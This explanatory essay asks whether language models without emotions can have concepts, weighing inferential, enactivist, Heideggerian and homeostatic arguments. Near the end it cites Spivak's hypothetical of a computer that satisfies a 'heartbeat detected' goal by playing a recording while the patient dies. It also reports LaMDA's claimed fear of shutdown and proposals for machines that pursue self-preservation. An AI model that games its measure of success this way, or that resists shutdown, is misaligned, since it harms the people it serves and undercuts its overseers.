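# Whether language models without emotional states can have concepts and conceptual thought

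## What is being asked: concepts, emotions and how language models produce text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies usually train it further to act as an assistant, like the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A concept is a reusable component of thought. For example, the concept GRIEF, written in capitals to distinguish it from the word "grief", is part of the thought that Anna is grieving, the thought that grief fades, and the question whether elephants grieve. Language models write fluently about grief, the smell of lavender and prime numbers, but they have no living body and, on the usual view, feel nothing. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such a system has concepts and thinks with them, or only produces words that express concepts to the people who read them.

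*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes it as an open question whether language models have concepts with "the key properties of human concepts". There is little agreement on what those properties are, although the wording assumes some. One dispute is whether they include a capacity for emotion.

### How a language model works

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "class" may be a single token, while "lavender" may be split into two or three. The model then assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "class" is the same whether the sentence is about schools or social rank.

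The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information across the text. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model updates the vector for "it" by computing a weight for each of the tokens it draws on. If the weights are 0.6 for "class", 0.1 for "student" and 0.3 spread over the rest, the update contains mostly information from "class", and later layers can treat "it" as standing for the class. Many attention "heads" do this in parallel in each layer, and some come to specialize, for instance in matching verbs to their subjects. By the last layers, each vector reflects much of its context.

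From the final vectors the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", nearly all of the probability should go to "be". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again, so a thousand-token essay on grief takes about a thousand runs.

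The model computes these probabilities using its weights, the adjustable numbers on the network's internal connections. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes the rules for computing the probabilities by hand. During pretraining, the model predicts tokens in a body of text that often contains trillions of words. Each prediction receives a score called the loss, usually −log P(actual next token). The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

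Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its replies, favoring those that are helpful, honest and harmless. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers don't build in a concept or feeling of grief at any stage, so if a model has anything like either, it arose because it helped the model predict text or produce replies that people ranked highly.

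### The word, the concept and the experience

PRIME NUMBER, LAVENDER and GRIEF make good test cases because they involve sensation and feeling in different ways. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly, and people don't perceive it with their senses. Lavender is a shrub with purple flowers, and most people know it partly by its scent. Grief is itself an emotion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives it as an example of a long-lived one, in contrast to anger. A thinker without emotions would seem to be at a considerable disadvantage with grief but not with primes. Lavender raises a separate worry about thinkers that lack senses.

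Having a word, having the concept and having the experience are different things, and it is possible to have one without another. A four-year-old who has learned to chant "two, three, five, seven" on hearing "prime numbers" has the word without the concept. A dog whose companion has died may go through something like grief with no word for it and probably no concept of it. Someone born without a sense of smell has never experienced the scent of lavender, but can know where it grows, what perfumers do with it and why people keep it in drawers. It would be odd to say this person lacks the concept LAVENDER, though their concept may seem incomplete.

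Language models can use words such as "lavender", and hardly anyone thinks that a system that takes in only text has smelled lavender. People disagree about whether these models have the concepts, and the answer depends partly on what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as "the building blocks of thoughts" and reports three main views of what they are.

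Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, items inside the thinker that stand for things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares them to words on a page. Like words, they are physical things that carry content, and a person who thinks about birds on two occasions uses two instances of the same concept. On this view, a model has the concept PRIME NUMBER only if some pattern of activity inside it stands for primes and the model uses that pattern again whenever primes come up.

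Philosophers in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein identify concepts with abilities rather than mental representations. On this view, whether a language model has concepts depends on what it can do. Michael Dummett argued that pointing to an inner item explains nothing. If an image of a cat comes to mind when someone thinks about cats, we still have to explain what makes that image mean *cat*, and a further inner item would raise the same problem. Defenders of representations reply that abilities need explaining too, and that representations explain them.

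Other philosophers, following Gottlob Frege, take concepts to be meanings, which are abstract objects that exist whether or not anybody thinks of them. They say that thinkers "grasp" these objects, but this metaphor needs explaining. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, accordingly distinguishes the question of what concepts are from the question of what it is to possess one. The second question is the relevant one for language models. Concept possession means whatever a thinker must be able to do, or be like, to have a given concept, and we can investigate it without first deciding whether concepts are representations, abilities or abstract objects.

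Having a concept can be a matter of degree. Stokhof (2025) observes in *On Travelling Concepts* that people ascribe understanding by degrees and relative to a comparison class, as when a child understands something well for a four-year-old. Conceptual thought means combining concepts to reason, judge or plan, as opposed to reacting to a stimulus or repeating words.

### Tests for having a concept

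The simplest test of whether someone has a concept is sorting. Someone who has the concept CAT can tell cats from other things, and Stokhof counts correct sorting as evidence of understanding even when the sorter uses no words. To test for PRIME NUMBER, one might ask someone to sort 91 and 97 (97 is prime; 91 is 7 × 13). People do not always sort by appearance. Most people, including children, judge that a dog is still a dog after surgery makes it look like a raccoon.

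A second approach is based on inferential role, meaning what follows from a claim, what supports it and what it rules out. A person with the concept PRIME NUMBER can infer "97 is not a multiple of 7" from "97 is prime". A person with the concept GRIEF can infer "Her brother mattered to her" from "Anna is grieving for her brother", and will find it strange to hear also that Anna never cared whether he lived. The inference about Anna depends on what grief is rather than on a rule of formal logic. Philosophers call such steps material inferences, a term that *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) connects with people's actual inferential practices and social norms.

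The generality constraint concerns recombination. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, trace it to the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans's condition, published in 1982, is that anyone able to think that a is F also has the "conceptual resources" to entertain the thought that a is G, where G may be any property they have some idea of. Elsewhere Evans lets the subject of the thought vary as well. So take someone who can think these two thoughts:

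- Anna is grieving.
- Ben is asleep.

By Evans's condition, this person, who thinks that Anna is grieving, can also think that Ben is grieving and that Anna is asleep. If they can never think that Ben is grieving, there is reason to doubt that their original thought had ANNA and GRIEVING as separate parts. It may have been a single unstructured response to the look on Anna's face.

Evans meant this as a constraint on theories of human thought. Later philosophers, among them Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp, turned it into a criterion for whether a creature has conceptual thought at all. Whether a creature meets it depends a good deal on how strictly one reads it. Evans excused thinkers from combinations that cross categories, so someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that human thought may meet the constraint only approximately.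 *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version. Clapp and Duhau find that a reader has to decide what sort of ability the thinker needs, what counts as entertaining a thought, and how many of the recombinations the thinker must manage. Taking the strict option on all three makes the constraint implausible even for people, while taking the lax option on all three makes it close to trivial.

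Whether language models meet the constraint depends almost entirely on what "entertaining" a thought means. Any current model will produce the sentence "Ben is grieving" on request and go on to write sensibly about Ben. If that is enough, models easily meet the constraint. Evans also required that the thinker know what it would be for the thought to be true. The two sides disagree about whether a language model knows what it would be for Ben to grieve, so the constraint cannot settle their disagreement unless they first agree on how to read it.

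Another question is whether anything in the thinker carries information about the thing it is thinking about. Conceptual atomists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that a concept gets its content from its relation to the world, not from its relations to other concepts. According to Millière and Buckner, many theories of representation require an internal state that reliably carries information about its object and a system that uses the information. The state must also be capable of being wrong. For example, a frog's brain state can misrepresent a bee as a fly only if something makes the state about flies rather than about either flies or bees.

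These tests give different results for the same system when the concept is LAVENDER. The table compares a text-only model, a person with no sense of smell, and an electronic nose whose chemical sensors switch on a light when they detect lavender oil.

| | Sorting | Inferential role | Generality constraint | Carrying information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic nose | Passes, on samples of air | Fails | Fails | Passes |
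| Person born without smell | Passes by sight, fails by scent | Passes | Passes | Passes, through sight, touch and other people's reports |
| Text-only language model | Passes on written descriptions; cannot take in a sprig | Gives the right conclusions; whether it infers them is open | Gives the recombined sentences; whether it entertains the thoughts is open | At best indirectly, through what people have written |

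Someone who regards inferential role as decisive will rank the language model far above the electronic nose, while someone who cares most about contact with the world may well rank the nose first. Further observation of either machine would not resolve their disagreement. The comparison also depends on the concept. The model's handicap in sorting largely disappears with PRIME NUMBER, since numerals are text and the model can take in "91" about as directly as anyone can. Many current models also accept images, which helps with how lavender looks but not how it smells.

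### What "no emotional states" can mean

Affect is the general name for emotions, moods and states of pleasure or displeasure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these phenomena all have valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant. Researchers agree on little else. Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett call emotions "essentially contested concepts", and one of the open disputes they list is whether conscious experience is central to emotions or a by-product.

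The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on emotion describes a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges that the bear is dangerous and fixes their attention on it. Their heart speeds up, their jaw drops, they have an urge to run, and the experience feels awful. Theorists disagree about which of these is the fear, and each answer gives a different meaning to the claim that language models have no emotions.

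One answer comes from the psychologist William James, who argued in 1884 that danger sets off bodily changes and that "our feeling of [bodily] changes as they occur IS the emotion". If he was right, something without a heart, glands or muscles has no emotions, because it has no such changes to feel.

Another answer defines emotions by what they do. On this view, a functional emotion is an internal state that influences behavior as an emotion would, whether or not it is felt. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states that are "conceptually independent of conscious experience". They control behavior at a level between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow. An octopus that puffs itself up at a threat can have such a state even if it feels nothing, and Adolphs leaves open whether it feels anything.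 Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, go further and attribute emotions to groups, although the state resides in no single body. They count a group under threat as having collective fear when its shared attention narrows, its decisions speed up and the change lasts through the episode.

The remaining answer, which is closest to common sense, is that fear is the awful feeling. A feeling, in this sense, is the conscious experience of an emotion or bodily state. In people all these things usually occur together, which is why we use one word for them, but they don't have to. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes conscious feeling as one of several components of emotion that can operate at least partly independently.

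"Language models have no emotional states" can therefore mean that they undergo no bodily reactions, that they contain no functional emotions, or that they feel nothing. The bodily claim is true and needs no research. The functional claim has to be tested by experiment, and its truth is disputed. Researchers at Anthropic report "functional emotions" in the company's model Claude, but Goldenberg and Gross reject that conclusion. On the claim about feeling, Adolphs points out that science has no clear criteria for telling whether an animal has conscious experiences. It seems unlikely to be easier to tell with a machine that learned to talk about experience from people who have it.

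### The argument under test

The case against conceptual thought in language models, so far as it rests on emotion, comes to three lines:

1. Conceptual thought requires an affective life.
2. Language models have no affective life.
3. So language models have no conceptual thought.

The conclusion follows if "affective life" means the same thing in both premises, but no single meaning makes both easy to defend. If it means bodily reactions, (2) is safe, but (1) implies that nobody could think about prime numbers without such reactions, which needs considerable argument. If it means functional emotion, (1) gains some plausibility, since thinking may require that some things matter to the thinker's own processing and behavior, but researchers dispute (2). If it means feeling, (2) matches what most people believe about machines, though nobody can currently verify it, and (1) needs a reason why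 thought should depend on experience as well as function. An argument that relies on the functional sense for (1) and the bodily sense for (2) is invalid because it changes the meaning of the term between premises.

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a thinker must have feelings while thinking, or only that feelings are needed to acquire the concept. On the second, weaker reading, a person who once grieved and has since lost all capacity for emotion would keep the concept GRIEF. This reading is easier to defend for people, but it raises the question of whether a language model could acquire such a concept from the writing of people who did have feelings.

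There are three ways to resist the conclusion. One can deny (1), for instance by arguing that playing the right role in reasoning is all there is to having a concept. One can deny (2) and maintain that some language models do have an affective life, most likely in the functional sense. Or one can restrict (1) to certain concepts, and say that GRIEF requires an affective life while PRIME NUMBER does not. Language models would then lack some concepts but might think perfectly well with others. LAVENDER would be an awkward case, since what the model lacks there seems to be a sense of smell rather than an emotion.

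Even GRIEF may be a less secure example than it seems. Emotion Researcher's *A Science of Emotion without Feelings* imagines aliens, or AIs, that have no conscious experience and arrive on Earth to study its animals. They would have to invent a concept of emotion to explain what they observed, but it "would not be grounded in experiences". Adolphs and Andler use aliens for a similar purpose in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, and add that the aliens might divide up emotional states differently, with other concepts where humans have fear and sadness.

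The thought experiment makes it plausible that a thinker can have *some* concept of emotion without ever feeling an emotion, but it does not show that this concept would be our GRIEF. The aliens lack feeling by stipulation, but they presumably have goals, since they travel to another planet and build a science there, and they may have states that function as curiosity or alarm. The example therefore challenges (1) only if "affective life" means feeling rather than functional emotion.

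Even if the argument fails, language models might still lack concepts for reasons unrelated to emotion, for example because nothing connects their words to the world.

### Why fluent text does not decide the question

Descartes thought that no machine could arrange words so as to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Language models now do this, but their success doesn't prove that they understand. The philosopher Ned Block described the standard counterexample in 1981, a machine with a gigantic table of every possible conversation. It looks up what you have said and returns the reply stored next to it. This machine, now called "Blockhead", converses intelligently without understanding anything.

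Language models are not Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they produce text found nowhere in their training data and that they can memorize only so much. But a system that isn't a lookup table can still fall well short of understanding. It may do well on questions that resemble its training examples but fail when those questions are changed in ways that shouldn't matter. For this reason, cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying capacity the task was meant to reveal.

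A language model asked to write a letter of condolence has been trained on many such letters, most of them by people who knew what grief was. A model that had the concept GRIEF would write a good letter, but a model that had only learned how such letters usually go probably would too. Because a moving letter is about equally likely in either case, it is little evidence that the model has the concept. The reader's sense of being understood isn't further evidence, because it comes from the reader.

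Inferring that a language model cannot think because it only predicts the next token is also a mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores the training that follows pretraining and treats the training objective as a full account of what the system does. Natural selection shaped brains for survival and reproduction, yet brains can do algebra. Training for prediction might likewise have produced concepts, if concepts help with prediction, but we have to study the trained network to find out whether it did. Failures on tests need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a system may have a capacity and still fail due to something incidental in how the task is presented.

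Better evidence comes from testing a model on new problems and from experiments on its internal workings. When a model classifies 91 as composite, that fact may have appeared many times in its training data. If it correctly factors a twelve-digit number that appears on no web page, without a calculator, memorization is a much less likely explanation. The evidence is stronger still if researchers can find the internal steps that produced the answer, alter one, and see the answer change as expected.

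## The view that nothing is understood unless something is at stake

In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", the American philosopher John Haugeland argued that a being to which nothing matters cannot follow even an ordinary story. He wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Haugeland had in mind programs that followed explicit logical rules. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) argues that the point also holds for language models, although they can now do most of what Haugeland thought computers would fail at.

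This view supports the premise that conceptual thought requires an affective life, but it adds that an affective life requires things to matter to the thinker, which is possible only if the thinker has something to gain or lose. On this view, a functional emotion might not be enough, because a machine could have a state that made it behave as if it were afraid even though it had nothing to lose.

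### Why following a story might take care

Haugeland distinguished four ways in which making sense of words depends on much more than the words themselves. One concerns consistency. To decide that an unfamiliar machine is playing chess, we have to interpret its outputs as moves, and whether an output is a sensible queen move depends on the moves before it. We interpret people's beliefs in a similar way. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes on Haugeland's essay, gives the example of someone lying down in the middle of a road. They may be tired or protesting against lorries, and we can't tell which without assuming a lot about their other beliefs.

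A reader also needs common sense. In Haugeland's sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", grammar alone allows "it" to refer to the bathtub. And a reader needs a sense of the whole situation. In one of Haugeland's stories, Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story never mentions a reflection, so the reader has to work out that Khoja mistook one for the moon.

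Lemelin accepts that current language models appear to manage all of this. ChatGPT readily explains that the raincoat was wet. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who long stressed computers' lack of common sense, now concede that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous pronouns like the one in the raincoat sentence. Haugeland's case against language models therefore rests on his fourth requirement, "existential holism", which concerns the reader more than the text.

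Haugeland's main example is an anecdote about a friend whose tame white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded. Most people find this funny, and Haugeland thought they do because she was embarrassed. But people can be embarrassed only if they have a sense of who they are that matters to them and that events can compromise. So a reader with no such sense would know that the woman let down her jeans in public, and perhaps that people call this embarrassing, without seeing what was embarrassing about it.

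The reader doesn't need to have been through the same thing to understand a character. In another of the stories, Lucifer explains his expulsion from heaven by having a new friend praise him for hours. When the friend gets bored and suggests taking turns, Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said to God. The joke is that he passes off a catastrophic betrayal as a small social slip. Readers who have never rebelled against God can understand it because they have felt guilty and been tempted to make an offense sound smaller.

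Haugeland's third example is a fable of Aesop's about grief. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The father cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farm animals in return. The farmer then brings the snake a gift and proposes that, since they are even, they should be friends. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. To see why the snake is right, a reader has to see that some losses can't be made up for, and Haugeland thought that only someone who could suffer a loss would see this. A reader who merely counted the harms on each side might agree with the farmer.

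He also denied that these were special, literary cases. Outside a few restricted domains such as chess and airline reservations, he wrote, "the most ordinary conversations are fraught with life and all its meanings." If so, a reader who cares about nothing would also fail to understand everyday talk.

Language models are a difficulty for this view because they don't fail, at least by the standard Haugeland proposed. He thought language was a good test of intelligence because we can ask clearly whether a text enables a candidate to answer what it would enable competent people to answer. For the rat story, he suggested a translation test. German has several equivalents of "sheepish", some suggesting simplicity or stupidity and others bashfulness, and he thought that only a translator who appreciated the embarrassment could choose correctly. Current language models can choose a word for bashfulness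 and explain the choice, so either they appreciate the embarrassment or the choice doesn't require it.

### Care as a condition of understanding

Lemelin holds that care changes what a being's other abilities are, so a language model can give the right answers without understanding. He calls this reading "transformative" and the opposing one "additive". On the additive view, a language model that handles Haugeland's examples of chess moves, raincoats and Khoja has most of what understanding takes, and needs only one more component, such as a sense of self. Haugeland's essay can seem to support the additive view because it takes up one requirement after another. On the transformative view, a being that cares and a system that doesn't might produce the same sentence by exercising different capacities, only one of which is understanding.

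The argument relies on Martin Heidegger, whose *Being and Time* Haugeland interpreted in later work. Heidegger used "care" for the general way people's own lives are an issue for them. People find themselves in circumstances they didn't choose, they are absorbed in what is in front of them, and they are always heading toward something they might become. Suppose a woman reads a letter announcing that her firm will close. She understands it through her years at the firm, the work she was doing that morning and the future she had expected, which are connected because they all belong to her life. Lemelin matches Haugeland's first three requirements to the present, the past and the future, and argues that they can't be separate achievements, because a system that passes three separate tests still has no life in which past, present and future are connected.

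Care in this sense also involves responsibility. Lemelin gives the example of a biologist studying cell division, who has to attend to the details, question results that don't replicate, and be ready to abandon a whole framework if it stops working, even if that means losing a professional identity. When Haugeland and Heidegger connect understanding with death, they mean this collapse of a way of making sense of things, not biological death. Language models have nothing of this kind to lose, and Lemelin concludes that things are not "available" to them as the things they are.

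This explains why someone might think responsibility is part of having concepts. Having the concept CELL partly means treating some observations as impossible for cells, and a person who would accept whatever the microscope displayed would hardly be studying cells. But the requirement seems too strong. A four-year-old can tell dogs from cats and reason about them without being able to take responsibility for a framework of classification. Lemelin requires only the capacity to take responsibility, but even this seems to come later in childhood than the first concepts.

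The transformative reading depends on a comparison with perception that Lemelin adapts from Matthew Boyle. Boyle argues that rationality changes human perception so thoroughly that people and other animals perceive in different ways, but he doesn't deny that other animals perceive. If human understanding and a language model's processing are related as human and animal perception are, the natural conclusion is that models understand in a different and perhaps poorer way. Lemelin needs a further reason to say that they don't understand at all. Testing outputs couldn't provide that reason, because on his view two systems could produce the same outputs and differ in understanding.

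### From staying alive to speaking

Enactive philosophy offers a reason that depends less on Heidegger. Enactivists hold that minds are activities of living bodies in their surroundings. Sense-making is their term for a living being's way of finding things good or bad for its own continued existence. Their argument starts with organisms that have no language at all:

1. A living thing has to keep itself going. A bacterium takes in nutrients and rebuilds its parts, and falls apart if it stops.
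2. Some things are therefore good or bad for it. Sugar helps the bacterium to continue and strong acid destroys it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a pebble.
3. These things therefore have significance for it. The bacterium approaches the sugar as food, and nobody outside has to assign it that role.
4. Language builds on this significance. People with bodies to look after and relationships to lose use words to influence themselves and one another.
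5. A language model doesn't have to keep itself going, so nothing has significance for it, and its words express none of its own.

On the enactive view, which Chen and Chen (2026) summarize in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, language is a social activity that changes what the participants can do next and exposes them to consequences. They take three conditions for this activity from Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann (2024). A speaker must have a body with its own capacities and history (embodiment) and take part in an exchange that each side helps to regulate (participation). The speaker's continued existence must also not be guaranteed (precariousness).

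A condolence letter illustrates all three. Someone writing to a bereaved friend may remember funerals they have attended. The friend's reply will affect what the writer says next, and a careless phrase could damage the friendship. A chatbot that produces the same letter has attended no funerals and loses nothing if a phrase is careless. Unless it keeps a record of the exchange, the friend's reply does not affect how it writes later. Birhane and McGann conclude that language models are not linguistic agents in the way people are.

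That conclusion is about agency, and extending it to concepts takes a further argument, which Fuchs (2025) offers in *The experiential basis of concepts*. He argues that the concept CHAIR develops out of what people do with chairs, and that their brains simulate those actions when they later think of a chair. In his view, abstract concepts arise partly by metaphor from bodily experience and partly from making sense of things with other people. He traces categorization itself to experience with containers. Saying that 97 is "in" the set of primes, for example, treats a category as having an inside and an outside. Psychological experiments can also test how much feeling and bodily experience contribute to what words mean to people.

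Even if Fuchs is right about where human concepts come from, it doesn't follow that nothing else could have them. Mathematicians may have first understood sets by thinking of boxes, but a set with infinitely many members has properties that no box has, and people reason about it from its definition. The five steps have a similar gap. The first three are plausible, but they also show that having something at stake isn't sufficient for having concepts, because a bacterium has something at stake and presumably has no concepts. The fourth describes how language works for living beings. The fifth assumes that significance can arise only from the need to stay alive, which the earlier steps don't establish.

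Enactivists also have to explain how something without sense-making can write so well. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, attribute this to human language. They argue that much of the meaning of words lies in how people use them, and that this use leaves regular patterns in text, which a language model can recombine without any experience of its own. The paper compares the result to a collage, and language to a glove shaped by the hands of generations of speakers, which moves with no hand inside it when a language model writes.

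Durt and his co-authors gave the language model GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked whether the respondent had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. Its answer described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and could easily pass for a real participant's. Since GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic, they conclude that "convincing talk of subjective experience does not require subjective experience." They give a similar explanation for the statement by Google's model LaMDA that it had a very deep fear of being shut down, which an engineer took as a sign of sentience. The computer that dreads being switched off has been a cliché at least since *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the confessional phrases that made the fear sound deep are clichés too.

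This explains well why a language model's reports of grief or fear carry little weight, but it explains less well how a model succeeds on unfamiliar problems. Durt and colleagues allow that recombined patterns can make new sense, but they hold that it is the reader who makes sense of them. A reader can supply the feeling in a condolence letter, but whether a new factorization is correct doesn't depend on the reader.

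### Bodies that can fail

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects stakes with feeling. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a discussion of empathy in robots, quotes his definition of feelings as "the expression of human flourishing or human distress" in mind and body. The definition draws on the idea of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, energy and other internal conditions within survivable limits. On this account, feelings signal the condition of a body that can fail. Hunger, for example, signals that energy is running low, and pain signals that tissue is under threat. The writer Ted Chiang also ties emotion to having a body.

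A robot vacuum cleaner already does something similar when it detects that its battery is low and returns to its charging station. Yet few people think it feels bad about its battery, and *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* asks what distinguishes regulating a state from feeling it. Part of Damasio's answer is that the state has to appear in a mind as well as in a control circuit. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, he and Kingson Man say that present robots "are not designed to represent the internal state of their operations" in a form that would let them experience it.

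In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio propose building machines for which something might be at stake. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open whose goals these are. A chess program's goal of winning, for example, comes from its programmer. Man and Damasio suggest giving a machine the goal of preserving itself, from which other goals would follow, and a vulnerable body whose condition it has to regulate. They expect that such a machine would have to develop something equivalent to feelings to guide its behavior.

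On this view, the machine's vulnerability has to be real. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists falling battery charge, damaged sensors and irreversible failure at a task as possible stakes, provided that they help control the machine and the designers don't "merely" describe them in text. Telling a chatbot that its battery is at 5 percent therefore doesn't give it a stake. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) contrasts a system built on self-regulation with language models, which "lack existential stakes". It adds that the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that consciousness depends on life, accepts that robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis". So the appeal to stakes doesn't rule out machines in general. Haugeland wrote only that machines lack personal involvement "at present".

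Chen and Chen have tried to build a speaker with stakes. They turn Birhane and McGann's requirements into a definition that engineers can check:

SLA(x) := E(x) ∧ LP(x) ∧ Pr(x)

A system x has "synthetic linguistic agency" if it is embodied, participates in language and is precarious, all within one continuing individual. Their classification of existing systems shows how the conditions come apart:

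| System | Embodiment | Participation | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory | No | No | No |
| Personal assistant that remembers its user | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that carries out spoken instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that regulates its own energy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chen and Chen's "embodied mortal agent" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The embodied mortal agent has a simulated body whose health can run out. It learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it, and chooses its words according to how they are likely to affect its survival. In controlled experiments, its choice of words depended on the state of its body and its history with the partner. When Chen and Chen reset the body after each encounter, the agent's words still influenced the partner, but this influence no longer affected how long the agent survived. Stakes therefore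 measurably affected what the agent said and why.

They also count six earlier systems as meeting the definition. One is a simulation called DECIDE-SIM, in which four agents run by language models negotiate and trade power. Each agent's supply falls every turn, and an agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently. This is a difficulty for the claim that concepts require stakes. The same kind of language model fails all three conditions in a chat window and meets them in a game, with no change to its weights. If it lacked the concept DANGER in the chat window, it is hard to believe that it acquired the concept by being given a power supply that runs down.

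A defender can reply that these stakes are imitations, because the language model survives the "death" of a character in a simulation. This is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what would count as real stakes. In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) imagines a language model that runs its own servers and would lose its weights forever if it failed. Spivak thinks even that might not be enough, because something would still have to make the model want the servers to be all right. Nobody yet knows how to build something that minds the risk of its own destruction.

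### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese, one of the three philosophers who introduced the image of the empty glove, has since changed his position. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered* he argues that the success of language models puts enactivists in a dilemma. They had long held that only a living being with its own meaningful perspective on the world could have the linguistic competence that language models now have. So either language models are sense-makers without being alive, or linguistic competence doesn't need sense-making.

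Froese argues for the first option, against Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser. Their 2024 book *The Blind Spot* argues that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant in a situation. In an article for Big Think, Frank describes experience as "the precondition, the prerequisite, for everything else", including ideas and theories. Froese replies that the claim about relevance draws much of its support from past failures of AI. Programs used to struggle with common-sense knowledge because they couldn't tell which of countless facts mattered, but language models have overcome this problem in practice.

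His other reason concerns Frank, Thompson and Gleiser's view that human thinking is inseparable from lived experience. If a machine can converse, interpret fables and follow jokes without experience or sense-making, then these abilities don't depend on experience as such, and it becomes harder to insist that they do in humans. Froese would rather accept that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with their own form of embodiment that depends on technology. Enactivists could then investigate which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

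If sense-making is by definition a living being's concern with its own continuation, language models can't do it, so Froese has to loosen the definition. Something other than survival must then make things good or bad for a language model. The training loss is a poor candidate, because it shaped the weights much as natural selection shaped the wings of birds, and natural selection can shape a wing without anything being good or bad for the wing. A deployed model also typically has no loss to reduce. Nor is it obvious whether the weights or an individual conversation would have the stakes, since the same weights may run thousands of conversations at once and don't change when one ends.

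A defender of the original view could choose the second option and deny that it has the consequences Froese fears. If a machine does something without sense-making, that doesn't show that people do it without sense-making, just as airplanes that fly without flapping their wings don't show that birds could. The defender can add, following Durt and his co-authors, that a language model's competence depends on people's sense-making rather than its own. It could not have trained on text about grief if people had not grieved and written about it. Noller (2025) similarly treats AI as part of a wider human practice, shaped by people's purposes and norms, rather than as a separate mind.

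The second option seems only to move the problem elsewhere unless its defender can say what sense-making contributes if competence doesn't require it. Haugeland began from the thought that a reader who didn't care would miss the point of the story. If a system without care can state the point, translate the story and answer new questions about it, then care isn't necessary for doing those things. It might still explain why anyone tells stories or tries to understand them.

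### Having a concept and having a reason to use it

Spivak's account of calculation helps separate these roles. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job that many women held. Alan Turing identified the steps they carried out but left out their reasons for doing so. One might have cared about the project, another about feeding a family, and another about mathematics. Each had her own reason to do the work, while a machine that performs the same steps has none. Winograd (2025), in *What's up with AI*, similarly sets care apart from other proposed differences between people and computers, including understanding and thinking.

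The example is evidence against the idea that care gives a concept its content. The woman who worked for her family and the woman who loved mathematics cared about different things, but they could check each other's results because they had the same concepts of sum and product. If they needed care to calculate, it could only have been as a general background condition, like oxygen. Spivak compares intelligence to an electric current and care to voltage, which suggests that care drives thought without determining what the thought is about.

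Another of Spivak's examples looks like better support for the stronger claim. A computer in charge of a patient is instructed to treat detecting a heartbeat as success. It installs a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat, and the patient dies. A person who cared would have noticed that the measurement no longer tracked the patient's condition and would have rushed to help. But the example doesn't show that the computer lacked the concept PATIENT and had only a signal to maintain. A system could know that a recording isn't a heart and that the patient was dying, and play the recording anyway, as a corrupt doctor might. Such a doctor lacks concern for the patient, but nobody would say the doctor lacks medical concepts.

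The best argument that concepts themselves need stakes concerns error. A frog's brain state can misrepresent a bee as a fly only if something makes the response to the bee a mistake. Stakes can provide this, since flies feed the frog and bees sting it, so its own survival makes one response right and the other wrong. When an electronic nose misidentifies an oil, it is wrong only by its designers' standards. This account of error is an advantage of the enactive view, and it suits concepts like FOOD and DANGER well. It works much less well for PRIME NUMBER, because someone who takes 91 to be prime has made a mistake even if it never harms anybody. The standard comes from arithmetic, not from survival. Haugeland's own exception for restricted domains like chess allows for this.

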